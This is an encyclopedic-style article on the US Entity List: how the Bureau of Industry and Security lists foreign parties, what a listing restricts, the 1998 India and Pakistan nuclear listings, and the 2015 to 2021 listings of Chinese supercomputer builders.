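# The US Entity List and the blacklisting of foreign AI firms and laboratories

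## How the Entity List works and what it can reach

The Entity List is a public register of foreign companies, universities, laboratories, government bodies and individuals that need a license to receive American goods, software or technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls on commercial and dual-use items, publishes the list and handles license applications. Its stated policy for many listed parties is to presume refusal. In 1998, BIS listed the nuclear establishments of India and Pakistan after both countries tested nuclear bombs. Since 2015 it has listed Chinese supercomputer builders, face-recognition firms and chip designers, and in January 2025 it added a developer of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

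That last step made the list a possible way to hold back a particular AI laboratory. Whether it could stop or delay a project that another state considers dangerous depends first on the law, which determines what goods the list covers, whom it binds, and how much more it denies a Chinese laboratory that already faces restrictions because it is in China.

### The statute and the regulations

The Entity List's present legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act, which the president signed on August 13, 2018. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that the government judges a threat to national security and foreign policy, and to restrict exports of controlled items to them. The list predates the Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) widened the grounds for listing and wrote into its rules a listed party's right to ask for removal.

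The Act covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* applies the controls to foreign persons as well as Americans. A distributor in Kuala Lumpur who sells an American server to a listed firm in Shenzhen without a license breaks US law, just as a seller in Texas would.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Entity List can restrict only items that are "subject to the EAR", and BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out which items qualify. Anything physically in the United States does, including goods in transit, and so does anything of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made product qualifies if it contains more than a set share of controlled US content. Under the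 foreign direct product rules, some foreign-made goods qualify even with no American parts, because US technology or equipment was used to make them.

The set share is called the *de minimis* level. It is 25 percent of the product's value for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a small group of embargoed or terrorism-designated countries. If a Taiwanese company builds a $10,000 machine with $2,000 of controlled American parts, the American share is 20 percent, so the machine is outside the EAR if it goes to China but subject to them if it goes to Iran. Any amount of the relevant US content can be enough to bring certain high-performance computers and chip-making tools under the EAR, as well as foreign encryption technology that incorporates controlled American encryption technology.

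Companies can face large penalties for wrongly treating American goods as foreign-made. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes a case involving Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment. After BIS listed one of its customers, the company moved some assembly and testing to South Korea, and its compliance staff treated the finished equipment as foreign-made. BIS held that it was still American, and in February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allowed.

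Most items subject to the EAR need a license only for certain countries, uses or buyers. BIS puts the more sensitive items on the Commerce Control List and classifies the rest as "EAR99", largely ordinary goods that exporters can send to most buyers without a license. If a buyer is on the Entity List, exporters usually need a license to send it even EAR99 items.

### From proposal to listing

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure. Any member agency may propose an addition, and the committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless all the members agree to wait. Adding a party takes a majority, which is three votes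 when the Treasury does not take part. Removing a party or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one member can block it.

An agency that disagrees with the decision on a listing may appeal to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the president.

The legal standard is modest. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has engaged in, is engaging in, or poses a significant risk of engaging in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The regulation's illustrative examples include support for terrorism, harmful weapons transfers and obstruction of an end-use check (a visit or inquiry by US officials to find out who has an exported item and how they use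 it). The regulation also counts the protection of human rights abroad as a foreign policy interest.

A party can be added to the Entity List through no fault of its own. BIS keeps a separate Unverified List of parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm. If a party's government persistently refuses to let US officials check firms on the Unverified List, the committee may treat that refusal as sufficient grounds for adding the party to the Entity List. The only firm exclusion is that BIS may not use this power against a US person.

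BIS can list a company on the basis of risk alone. In November 2026, it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing a significant risk of their "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorized users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS did not say in the rule that any diversion had taken place.

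The standard is therefore unlikely to keep a laboratory whose work worries Washington off the list, but politics may. After the committee votes, BIS drafts the change and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the committee's procedure sets no deadline for this. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that the interagency panel had approved adding the language-model developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. The administration held the additions back to avoid friction with Beijing. Until BIS publishes an addition, the firm is not on the list and exporters do not have to apply the list's restrictions to it.

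The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives no warning before it publishes a listing, which the Act allows by exempting these rules from the usual requirements of advance notice and public comment. Its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) took effect on September 12, 2025, four days before its scheduled publication in the Federal Register. Goods already aboard a carrier on September 12 could still go to the buyer if they arrived by October 14. The lack of warning is clearly meant to keep firms from stocking up before they are listed.

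### What an entry contains

That September rule added several companies in the Fudan Microelectronics group, a Chinese chip business. BIS gave its reasons in a few lines and published no underlying evidence. It said the companies had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernization, had taken part in China's advanced computing and chip sectors, and had directly supplied the country's military, government and security services.

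Each entry sets a license requirement and a review policy. For the Fudan companies, the requirement covers "all items subject to the EAR", which includes EAR99 goods as well as controlled ones, so even an office printer from an American warehouse needs a license. The requirement applies whenever a listed party is the purchaser, intermediary, recipient or final user, so routing the order through a trading company does not avoid it. Exporters cannot use license exceptions, the standing permissions to ship some controlled goods without applying for a license, unless the entry allows them.

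License applications for the Fudan companies face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse them unless there is a strong reason to approve them. The policy varies by entry. Three Turkish companies that BIS accused of diverting goods to Russia, listed in the same rule, face a flat policy of denial. A Chinese Academy of Sciences institute that BIS connected to China's high-altitude balloon program faces a presumption of denial for most items, but case-by-case review for those tied to US-government-supported use of American land-imaging satellite data. BIS can also add a footnote designation to an entry, which extends the license requirement to certain goods made abroad with US technology. Two of the Fudan companies, which BIS linked to the production of high-performance computing chips, received this designation.

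BIS can impose much the same restriction without a public listing. It can notify a particular exporter in writing that sales to a named party now require a license, for instance because the party looks like a front for a listed firm. It can also list an address, which extends the license requirement to anyone using it.

Removal from the list is slow by design. A listed party sends its reasons to the committee's chair, and the member agencies vote on the same timetable as for an addition, but removal requires a unanimous vote. The regulation allows removal when a party has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it, or no longer poses a significant risk. The committee's response is the agency's final decision and cannot be appealed within the Commerce Department. The committee also reviews the list once a year on its own initiative, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's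 published answers to exporters.

Recent penalties have fallen on sellers. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that six of the seven export enforcement actions in 2026, up to late June, arose from Entity List violations. These penalties give American suppliers and their foreign distributors good reason to avoid listed entities, and perhaps those associated with them.

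### What a listing leaves alone

All these restrictions apply to items going to the listed party. A listing does not freeze the party's bank accounts or stop Americans from buying its products, using its software or investing in it, although other laws may. News reports often confuse the Entity List with two other US lists. Americans must freeze the property of anyone on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals and stop nearly all dealings with them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies imposes no sanctions or export ban of its own, but bars the Defense Department from buying from the companies on it.

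The EAR excludes technology and most software that anyone may obtain and pass on freely, including material posted openly on the internet. It also excludes the results of fundamental research intended for publication, so a listed laboratory may read every paper that an American university publishes. This is a serious gap for a tool aimed at AI, because many AI methods have spread through papers and freely downloadable code.

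For years, cloud computing gave Chinese laboratories another way to avoid the Entity List's restrictions. A laboratory that rented time on American chips in a Malaysian data center imported nothing, so there was no shipment to the laboratory for the list to restrict. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that restricts sales of advanced chips to overseas data centers supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, whether or not those companies are on the list.

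For now, the restrictions also don't cover subsidiaries that aren't themselves listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has traditionally applied the restrictions only to the parties it names. In 2025 it wrote a rule to cover firms at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule suspended until January 10, 2027.

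### Two laboratories, three orders

Besides the Entity List, the United States has country-wide controls, which restrict a type of item for every buyer in a country. These controls already prevent unlisted Chinese firms from buying much of what a listed firm cannot buy. A listing is therefore best judged by its *marginal effect*, which is what the listed firm loses beyond what the country-wide controls already deny other Chinese firms.

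Two hypothetical AI laboratories in Beijing do the same work. BIS has put one on the Entity List under the usual terms, which require a license for all items subject to the EAR and set a presumption of denial. The other is on no US list and has no military customers. Each places three orders with American suppliers.

| Order | Unlisted laboratory | Listed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Top US AI chip | License needed | License needed; presumption of denial |
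| Ordinary US-made server | Normally no license | License needed; presumption of denial |
| US chip-design software | Depends on the program and its use | License needed for any non-public program; presumption of denial |

Both laboratories need a license for the chip, because the requirement for advanced computing items covers all of China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this requirement remained in place after the November rule. For this order, the listing can affect only how officials treat the license application. It may make no difference for the most advanced chips, but it does for some less advanced ones. Miller & Chevalier report that in January 2026 the government moved certain advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the exporter meets security, testing and production conditions.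 An unlisted laboratory may now be able to get one of those chips, while the listed laboratory still faces a presumption of denial under its own entry. A listing therefore makes more difference when country-wide controls are looser.

An ordinary server with no restricted chips can normally be sold to a civilian Chinese buyer without a license, but selling it to a listed laboratory requires one. It is unclear how much this hurts the laboratory, since Chinese manufacturers also make servers. The laboratory could also have bought the server without a license if a foreign company had built it with no more than 25 percent controlled US content and no special rule had applied.

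The rules are least clear-cut for design software. BIS controls some programs for China and not others, and what the buyer means to design can also trigger a license requirement. Whether an unlisted laboratory needs a license therefore depends on the details of its order, while a listed one needs a license in every case. Design software may be the listed laboratory's most serious loss if it hopes to design its own AI chips, because American firms lead the market and a Chinese substitute is harder to find than a Chinese server.

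Cadence Design Systems, one of those firms, sold design tools to a customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS said Cadence had reason to know that the name was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the list. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports, admitted 61 violations of the EAR and accepted combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. The US enforced the software restriction in this case, but a listed buyer still got the software, at least for a time, by using another name.

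### How long the list is

Kharon, a commercial data firm, put the list at more than 3,400 entities in September 2025. BIS added 29 entries that October and removed one in November, then changed nothing in the first half of 2026, by Miller & Chevalier's count. The seven Southeast Asian additions of November 2026 barely change the total.

China's share of the list is harder to determine. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from the nonprofit MITRE, counted more than 1,300 Chinese firms added since 2013. That would be about 38 percent of Kharon's total, but this is a rough estimate because the count may include firms that BIS has since removed and omits older entries such as Northwestern Polytechnical University, listed since 2001. China accounted for a larger share of recent additions, with 23 of the 32 in September 2025 and 19 of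 the 29 in October.

Published totals also differ because BIS files entries by country. The September rule announced 32 new entities, but it counted Fudan's Hong Kong company three times, under China, Singapore and Taiwan, and a mail-forwarding business twice, under Iran and the United Arab Emirates, so there were 29 separate organizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) lists 29 entries for October, made up of 26 entities and three addresses.

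## The first large blacklist: Indian and Pakistani nuclear establishments after the 1998 tests

The Entity List began on February 3, 1997, with a single entry, Ben Gurion University in Israel. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), as BIS was then called, published a short rule, *Entity List* (1997), that required a license to send the university computers in a certain range of speeds. The rule did not change the terms on which the university could buy anything else.

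Since 1991, American exporters had needed a license to sell to any Indian or Pakistani buyer that they knew, or had reason to know, was doing nuclear or missile work. They had no easy way to find out which buyers those were. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) could warn companies one at a time, but a published list warned them all. *BXA Facts Entities* (1997), a press release, described the listed buyers as developers of weapons of mass destruction or of the missiles used to deliver them.

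On June 30, 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) added nuclear establishments in five countries to the Entity List. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) named Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, and Israel's nuclear research center at Dimona. It also named the Bhabha Atomic Research Center (BARC) in Mumbai and the Indira Gandhi Center for Atomic Research (IGCAR) at Kalpakkam, both in India, and two Pakistani laboratories, the Khan Research Laboratories uranium-enrichment center at Kahuta and the Pakistan Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology. Exporters needed a license to send any of them any item subject to those regulations.

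The best-known nuclear laboratories in both countries were therefore on the list before the tests of May 1998. The tests are weak evidence that listing doesn't work, because restrictions less than a year old could hardly have interrupted programs that had been running for decades.

### The sanctions of 1998

India tested nuclear devices on May 11 and 13, 1998, and Pakistan followed on May 28 and 30. The Glenn Amendment, a US law, required the president to impose sanctions on any "non-nuclear-weapon state" that set off a nuclear device. BXA began refusing licenses to export goods on its nuclear and missile control lists to any buyer in either country, with a few exceptions, such as parts for the safety of civil aircraft.

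The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) also added names to the Entity List, a step it described as discretionary. *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998), which took effect on November 19, sorted the new names into three groups with different terms.

| Group | Examples | What needed a license | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government nuclear and missile bodies | India's Department of Atomic Energy and its space agency; Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission | All items subject to the EAR | Refusal for most nuclear and missile items, presumption of denial for the rest |
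| State-owned and private companies | Hindustan Aeronautics' aerospace division; Larsen & Toubro's Hazira works; trading firms in Islamabad | All items subject to the EAR | The same, but with likely approval for existing business unrelated to nuclear or missile work |
| Military bodies | Indian ordnance factories; Karachi's naval base | Everything except EAR99 goods | Refusal for most nuclear and missile items, presumption of denial for the rest |

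The Commerce Department announced 40 Indian and 46 Pakistani entities, "along with a number of subordinate entities", which made up most of the list. Congress later put the total at nearly 300.

BXA restricted a subordinate only if it listed that subordinate by name. The entry for India's Defence Research and Development Organization (DRDO), for example, covered only its New Delhi headquarters and the laboratories named elsewhere on the list. An exporter still needed a license to sell to an unlisted laboratory if it knew the goods were for nuclear or missile work. Because BXA had to name every site it wanted to cover, the list was long and untidy. The Kakrapar nuclear power station appeared twice, and Khan Research Laboratories had entries under three names.

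The list also included organizations with little apparent connection to nuclear weapons. In India, these included a military clothing factory, a food research laboratory, the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research and a center in Pune that developed advanced computers. In Pakistan, they included fertilizer plants, a soda ash works and the armed forces' pathology institute. BXA may have had reasons to suspect some of these, since a fertilizer plant can have military uses, but it published no reasons for individual entries.

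### How the list shrank

The United States lifted or eased most of the economic sanctions within months (Congressional Research Service, 2002). In its defense spending law for fiscal year 2000, Congress declared that controls on so many entities were inconsistent with US national security interests. It wanted the controls limited to entities that made "direct and material contributions" to weapons of mass destruction and missile programs.

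The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) removed 51 Indian entities and no Pakistani ones on March 17, 2000. The names in its *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000) include the clothing factory, the food laboratory and the Tata Institute. For the government bodies and companies in both countries that stayed on the list, BXA changed its policy on EAR99 goods from a presumption of denial to a presumption of approval. An Indian missile laboratory still needed a license to buy an American office printer, but it could now expect to get one.

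President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions on September 22, 2001, eleven days after the September 11 attacks. The government had been considering the step for some time, according to a State Department bulletin, International Information Programs' *Bush Lifts Sanctions Against India, Pakistan* (2001). Secretary of State Colin Powell described the waiver as a signal that "we will stand by our friends who stand by us". Pakistan's help would soon be very important in Afghanistan.

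The Bureau of Export Administration's *India and Pakistan* (2001), the rule that carried out the waiver, kept four Indian organizations and some of their subordinates on the list: the missile maker Bharat Dynamics, parts of DRDO, parts of the Department of Atomic Energy, and the Indian Space Research Organization (ISRO). Twenty Pakistani entities also remained. The bureau now reviewed applications for controlled goods case by case and presumed approval for EAR99 goods, so a listing no longer meant probable refusal.

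Later removals of Indian organizations from the list came out of negotiations between India and the United States. In January 2004 the two governments announced the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, a program in which each side took measures in turn. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for India Should Continue to Be Closely Monitored* (2007) describes how the United States dropped license requirements as it judged that India had completed its steps. In 2005 BIS took ISRO's headquarters off the list and stopped requiring licenses for EAR99 goods going to several of ISRO's subordinates. That July, Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would work toward full civil nuclear cooperation. ORF America's *Navigating Export Controls in U.S.-India Relations* dates the removal of DRDO and ISRO laboratories to 2010, and the change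 entered the regulations in early 2011.

BIS removed BARC and IGCAR from the list on January 16, 2025, more than 27 years after BXA had added them. It also removed Indian Rare Earths, a state mining and processing company. In the same rule, BIS added the Chinese language-model developer Zhipu. India's reprocessing, enrichment and heavy-water plants stayed on the list, as did most of its reactors outside international inspection. Exporters still need a license to sell to BARC if they know the goods are for nuclear explosives or for nuclear work outside inspection.

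In its rule, BIS gave energy cooperation, critical minerals and the wider partnership with India as the reasons for the removals, rather than any change in what BARC did. It also noted that India "has openly tested nuclear weapons". In BIS's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), the agency's head, Alan Estevez, presented the removals as an example of "incentives for working with the U.S."

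### Pakistan's different path

Pakistan began with slightly more headline names than India and kept many more of them after the 2001 cuts. The 20 that remained included Khan Research Laboratories, the Atomic Energy Commission and the national space agency, but more than half were small companies with names such as Allied Trading and Orient Importers and Exporters. This suggests that BXA worried about purchasing networks as much as laboratories, which makes sense because Pakistan bought much of its equipment through intermediaries.

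In November 2000 and September 2001, the United States had imposed separate two-year missile sanctions on particular Pakistani entities, and International Information Programs still listed these after the waiver. More than two decades later, the Bureau of Industry and Security was still adding Pakistani names to the Entity List. Its *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), published ten days before the Indian removals, added one.

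### What the listings cost

The United States sold India few of the goods the sanctions singled out. *India and Pakistan*, the Commerce Department's 1999 assessment of the controls, put licenses for those goods at less than $10 million in the year before the sanctions. That was below 0.3 percent of total US exports to India, which were $3.5 billion in 1997. For Pakistan, Commerce estimated that refusing all nuclear and missile items would cost about $1.3 million a year. In the two fiscal years before the listing, it had approved just four applications, worth about $407,000 in total, for the Pakistani bodies it then listed.

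These figures leave out the ordinary goods that had needed no license until BXA listed the buyer. Commerce could not estimate that trade, but it expected a considerable effect on American exporters because the listed bodies included some of India's largest industrial firms. Overall trade figures show little effect. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) put US exports to India in the first nine months of 1999, when the listing was in full force, 8 percent above 1998 levels. Exports of industrial machinery had fallen by a quarter in the first eight months of 1998, but that was before the November listing.

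The license records for fiscal year 1998 also predate the listing, since the year ended on September 30, seven weeks earlier. Commerce refused 211 applications for India that year, worth $9 million, and approved 461, worth $138 million. It returned another 677 without a decision. The refusals reflect older controls and the denial policy that followed the tests. Refusals later became rare. By 2009 the denial rate for India was 2.1 percent, according to Wolf (2010), a speech by a senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022* reports four denials among 1,226 applications.

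Wolf also said that 24 percent of US exports to India had needed a license ten years earlier, compared with about 0.3 percent in 2010. The listing explains only part of this fall. The applications Commerce received in fiscal 1998, before the big listing, were already worth $566 million, roughly 16 percent of a year's exports. Over the following decade Washington also dropped most of the controls it alone applied to India.

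Both countries could usually buy the restricted goods elsewhere. No other government imposed new controls of this kind, and Commerce acknowledged that many of the goods controlled only by the United States were available from numerous foreign sources. Rediff's *Sanctions Have Little Impact On India, Pak* (1999) reported that Japanese, European and other Asian suppliers had filled the gap. The US International Trade Commission put the cost of all the sanctions, including those on aid and finance, at as little as $320 million for India and $57 million for Pakistan. The listings can account for only some of that cost.

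India also already ran the main stages of its nuclear fuel cycle itself. BXA's 1998 list includes Indian uranium mines, fuel-fabrication lines, heavy-water plants, a uranium enrichment plant and a facility for machining beryllium. American refusals could still hurt a laboratory that needed a particular instrument.

Delay is harder to measure, because Commerce tracked costs to exporters, which are a poor guide to the time buyers lost. The clearest figures are for processing times. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that the average Indian application took 52 days in 2003 and 33 in 2007. A seven-week wait is inconvenient for a laboratory that needs a replacement part, but it would seldom determine whether a weapons program succeeded. For a buyer facing probable refusal in 1999, the relevant delay was the time needed to find another supplier, which these averages do not include.

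### Older restrictions

India and Pakistan already faced nuclear restrictions much older than the Entity List. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates limits on sales of reactors, fuel and related equipment. American law separately restricted nuclear trade with countries outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither India nor Pakistan had joined. These rules, along with the catch-all controls of 1991, would have applied to India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) even without the Entity List.

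The November 1998 listing therefore made the least difference to the organizations at the center of the weapons programs. BARC had needed a license for every American item since June 1997, and after the tests BXA was already refusing nuclear and missile goods to all of India. In November, BARC mainly lost the chance of a favorable decision on other goods. The Tata Institute lost more, because it had been able to buy ordinary American laboratory equipment freely and now needed a license that BXA would probably refuse. Often the organizations least involved with weapons lost the most, and BXA took many of them off the list in 2000.

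### Failure or bargaining chip?

Commerce said the sanctions were meant to get India and Pakistan to sign and ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests, refrain from deploying nuclear weapons and missiles, and stop making fissile material for weapons. Neither country signed the treaty. India still has plants outside international inspection, and BIS still lists them. Judged by those aims, the sanctions failed. In 1999, Commerce itself claimed only modest success, saying that they had expressed American displeasure and added weight to US diplomacy.

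This case does not prove that listing can never slow a program. The strictest terms, under which exports of even ordinary goods would probably be refused, lasted only sixteen months. They began after both countries had shown that they could build a bomb, and both could still buy from other suppliers. The brief American embargo did not reverse two mature programs, but few people would have expected it to. The case does not show what a longer embargo, backed by other suppliers, would have done to a program at an earlier stage.

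There is better evidence that the United States came to use the listings in bargaining. From 2004 it explicitly exchanged looser controls for Indian measures on nuclear safety and export control, and Estevez described the 2025 removals in similar terms. But the listings were a small part of the bargain that led to the nuclear agreement. India wanted access to foreign reactors and fuel, which required a change in American law and a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Removing ISRO from a Commerce Department list could not provide that access. BARC, the most prominent listing, stayed on the list for just over 16 years after the two countries signed the agreement in October 2008.

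It is also unclear how much the United States got in return. The Inspector General found that some government nonproliferation experts doubted whether India had fully carried out two of the export control steps it had promised, although BIS believed it had. In the Inspector General's view, a 2004 arrangement meant to strengthen India's commitments limited the usefulness of American end-use checks there.

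The 2001 waiver fits the bargaining account less well, because it gave relief to both countries without requiring either to give up any part of its nuclear program. By then Washington wanted help against terrorism. Over the next two decades it sought a far closer partnership with India than with Pakistan, and the Entity List reflected that difference. BARC was removed from the list while India kept its weapons, and its removal depended on what the Indian government could offer Washington rather than on the laboratory stopping any of its work.

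## Supercomputer builders, 2015 to 2021

The first entry on the Entity List, in 1997, restricted computer sales to an Israeli university. In February 2015 BIS again used the list to restrict computing. It added China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha that had built the world's fastest supercomputer, and three computing centers that housed NUDT's machines. BIS cited nuclear weapons concerns, as it had for its listings in India and Pakistan.

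A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one calculation. Engineers measure its speed in petaflops, each a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second, or in exaflops, each a thousand petaflops. China and the United States both stopped nuclear test explosions in the 1990s, and their weapons designers have since relied on simulations to study how warheads age and how new ones might behave. The American supercomputer El Capitan does this work for the US stockpile (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Designers of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, also need simulations because flight tests are expensive and wind tunnels can reproduce the conditions only briefly. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital to "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons" in the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing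 Entities to Entity List* (2021).

Washington was also able to withhold supercomputer hardware. India's laboratories had been able to buy most restricted goods from other countries, but NUDT's best machines ran on Intel processors, and no supplier outside the United States sold a close equivalent. Country-wide controls on advanced chips did not begin until 2022, so an unlisted Chinese buyer could normally get the same processors without a license. A listing therefore made more difference in this period than it did after those controls began.

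### The three rounds

| Date | Organizations listed | Stated grounds | License policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT; national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | NUDT used US parts to build two supercomputers that the US believed served nuclear weapons work | Case-by-case review |
| June 2019 | Sugon; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology; Higon and two Chengdu chip companies | Military customers or ownership; for the chip companies, their ties to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
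| April 2021 | Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; a Shanghai chip design center; national centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Buying US items for activities that supported China's military or weapons programs | Presumption of denial |

Each entry covered all items subject to the EAR and allowed no license exceptions. The first round was the mildest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) provided for case-by-case review of license applications, although Pakistani and Emirati parties in the same rule faced a presumption of denial.

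By 2019 the grounds for listing had widened from nuclear weapons to the military in general. Sugon, a large server maker, had publicly acknowledged military uses and customers for its computers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). The Jiangnan institute belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army. BIS listed Higon and the two Chengdu companies as a significant risk because Sugon owned most of Higon, which held stakes in the other two. It did not accuse any of the three of military work. The same rule tightened NUDT's entry to a presumption of denial.

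The 2021 reasons were the vaguest. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) accuses all seven organizations, in a single sentence, of supporting military actors, military modernization "and/or" weapons of mass destruction, without saying which of them did what. The best known was Phytium, a processor designer with close ties to NUDT. Its entry includes offices in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, the three cities whose computing centers BIS had listed in 2015.

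### Tianhe-2 loses its Intel chips

NUDT built Tianhe-2 in 2013 with 32,000 Intel processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi coprocessors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Intel's Xeon Phi Coprocessor Means for the Future of Supercomputing*. The coprocessors did most of the arithmetic. The machine had a theoretical peak of 54.9 petaflops. It reached 33.86 petaflops on Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a huge set of equations, and took first place in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

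The university planned to replace the coprocessors with Intel's next model, Knights Landing, and pass 100 petaflops. MyJoyOnline's *Intel hit by supercomputer chip ban* put the upgrade in 2015, while TOP500's *China Will Deploy Exascale Prototype This Year* gave 2016 as the target.

In August 2014, six months before the Entity List rule, Commerce told Intel that it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for particular supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server company, according to Intel's statement to The Register (2015). Intel applied, and Commerce refused. A private notice to one exporter thus did much to block the upgrade. The listing extended the restriction to every supplier and to all items subject to the EAR, which made it much harder for NUDT to get the chips through someone else.

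Lu Yutong, who had overseen the Tianhe machines, announced in 2015 that NUDT would go ahead with its own accelerator chip. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* pointed out that the university had probably been working on the chip for some time. If so, the American refusal gave NUDT a reason to use the chip sooner, and perhaps more money to finish it, but did not prompt the project.

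The new chip, the Matrix-2000, had more than twice the raw speed of the Intel coprocessor it replaced, according to The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer*. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, still had two Intel Xeon processors in every node. *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) gave its theoretical peak as 94.97 petaflops, a little short of the original goal. In September 2017 the work was about a quarter complete, and engineers expected to finish in November, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017). The machine placed fourth in the June 2018 ranking, with a Linpack score of 61.4 petaflops.

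Tianhe-2A was finished one to two years later than planned. The refusal probably caused less than two years of that delay, since Intel didn't put Knights Landing on general sale until mid-2016 and NUDT could hardly have finished an upgrade in 2015 without that chip. The refusal seems to have delayed the machine by about a year, perhaps somewhat more.

The United States had delayed NUDT, but China as a whole lost less. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place with 93 petaflops on Linpack. Its theoretical peak was 125 petaflops, so China passed 100 in the year NUDT had hoped to do so. The machine used Chinese processors instead of Intel's, and the Jiangnan institute had designed them, according to CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019). BIS did not list the institute for another three years.

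### Design tools under another name

In the most serious known breach of NUDT's listing, Cadence sold chip-design software to the university under the cover name Central South CAD Center. The sales began around the time of the 2015 listing, continued for years and came to about $45 million. Cadence admitted that, a few months after the listing, its head of sales in China had told colleagues to use the cover name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. Some of the technology later went to Phytium.

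Cadence agreed in 2025 to pay $140 million, roughly three times the value of the sales, which may well deter other suppliers. But the penalty came more than ten years after the listing and could not recover the tools or whatever NUDT had designed with them.

In its 2019 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had obtained goods under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four addresses missing from its original entry. BIS added that name and those addresses, but not Central South CAD Center. By April 2026 the entry had grown to four aliases and eight addresses, according to *National University of Defense Technology (NUDT)* (2026), a profile compiled from official lists. Some server makers have gone beyond using aliases and reappeared as new companies.

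Smaller purchases continue too. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a June 2026 procurement notice in which the Jinan center, listed in 2021, awarded a contract for "one batch" of Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers. A Tianjin company won with a bid of 148,500 yuan, about $22,000. Nvidia sells the desktop model openly in China, but the Jinan center could not lawfully get one without a license because it is listed. The purchase would add almost nothing to a supercomputer, but the center made it on a public government website, which suggests that it did not much fear the consequences.

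### Sugon, Hygon and the AMD license

Sugon's chip business began with a 2016 agreement to license technology from the American company AMD for $293 million plus royalties. AMD and Intel dominate the market for x86 processors, the type in most of the world's servers. The licensee was a Sugon subsidiary that BIS later listed as Higon and that now trades on the Shanghai stock exchange as Hygon.

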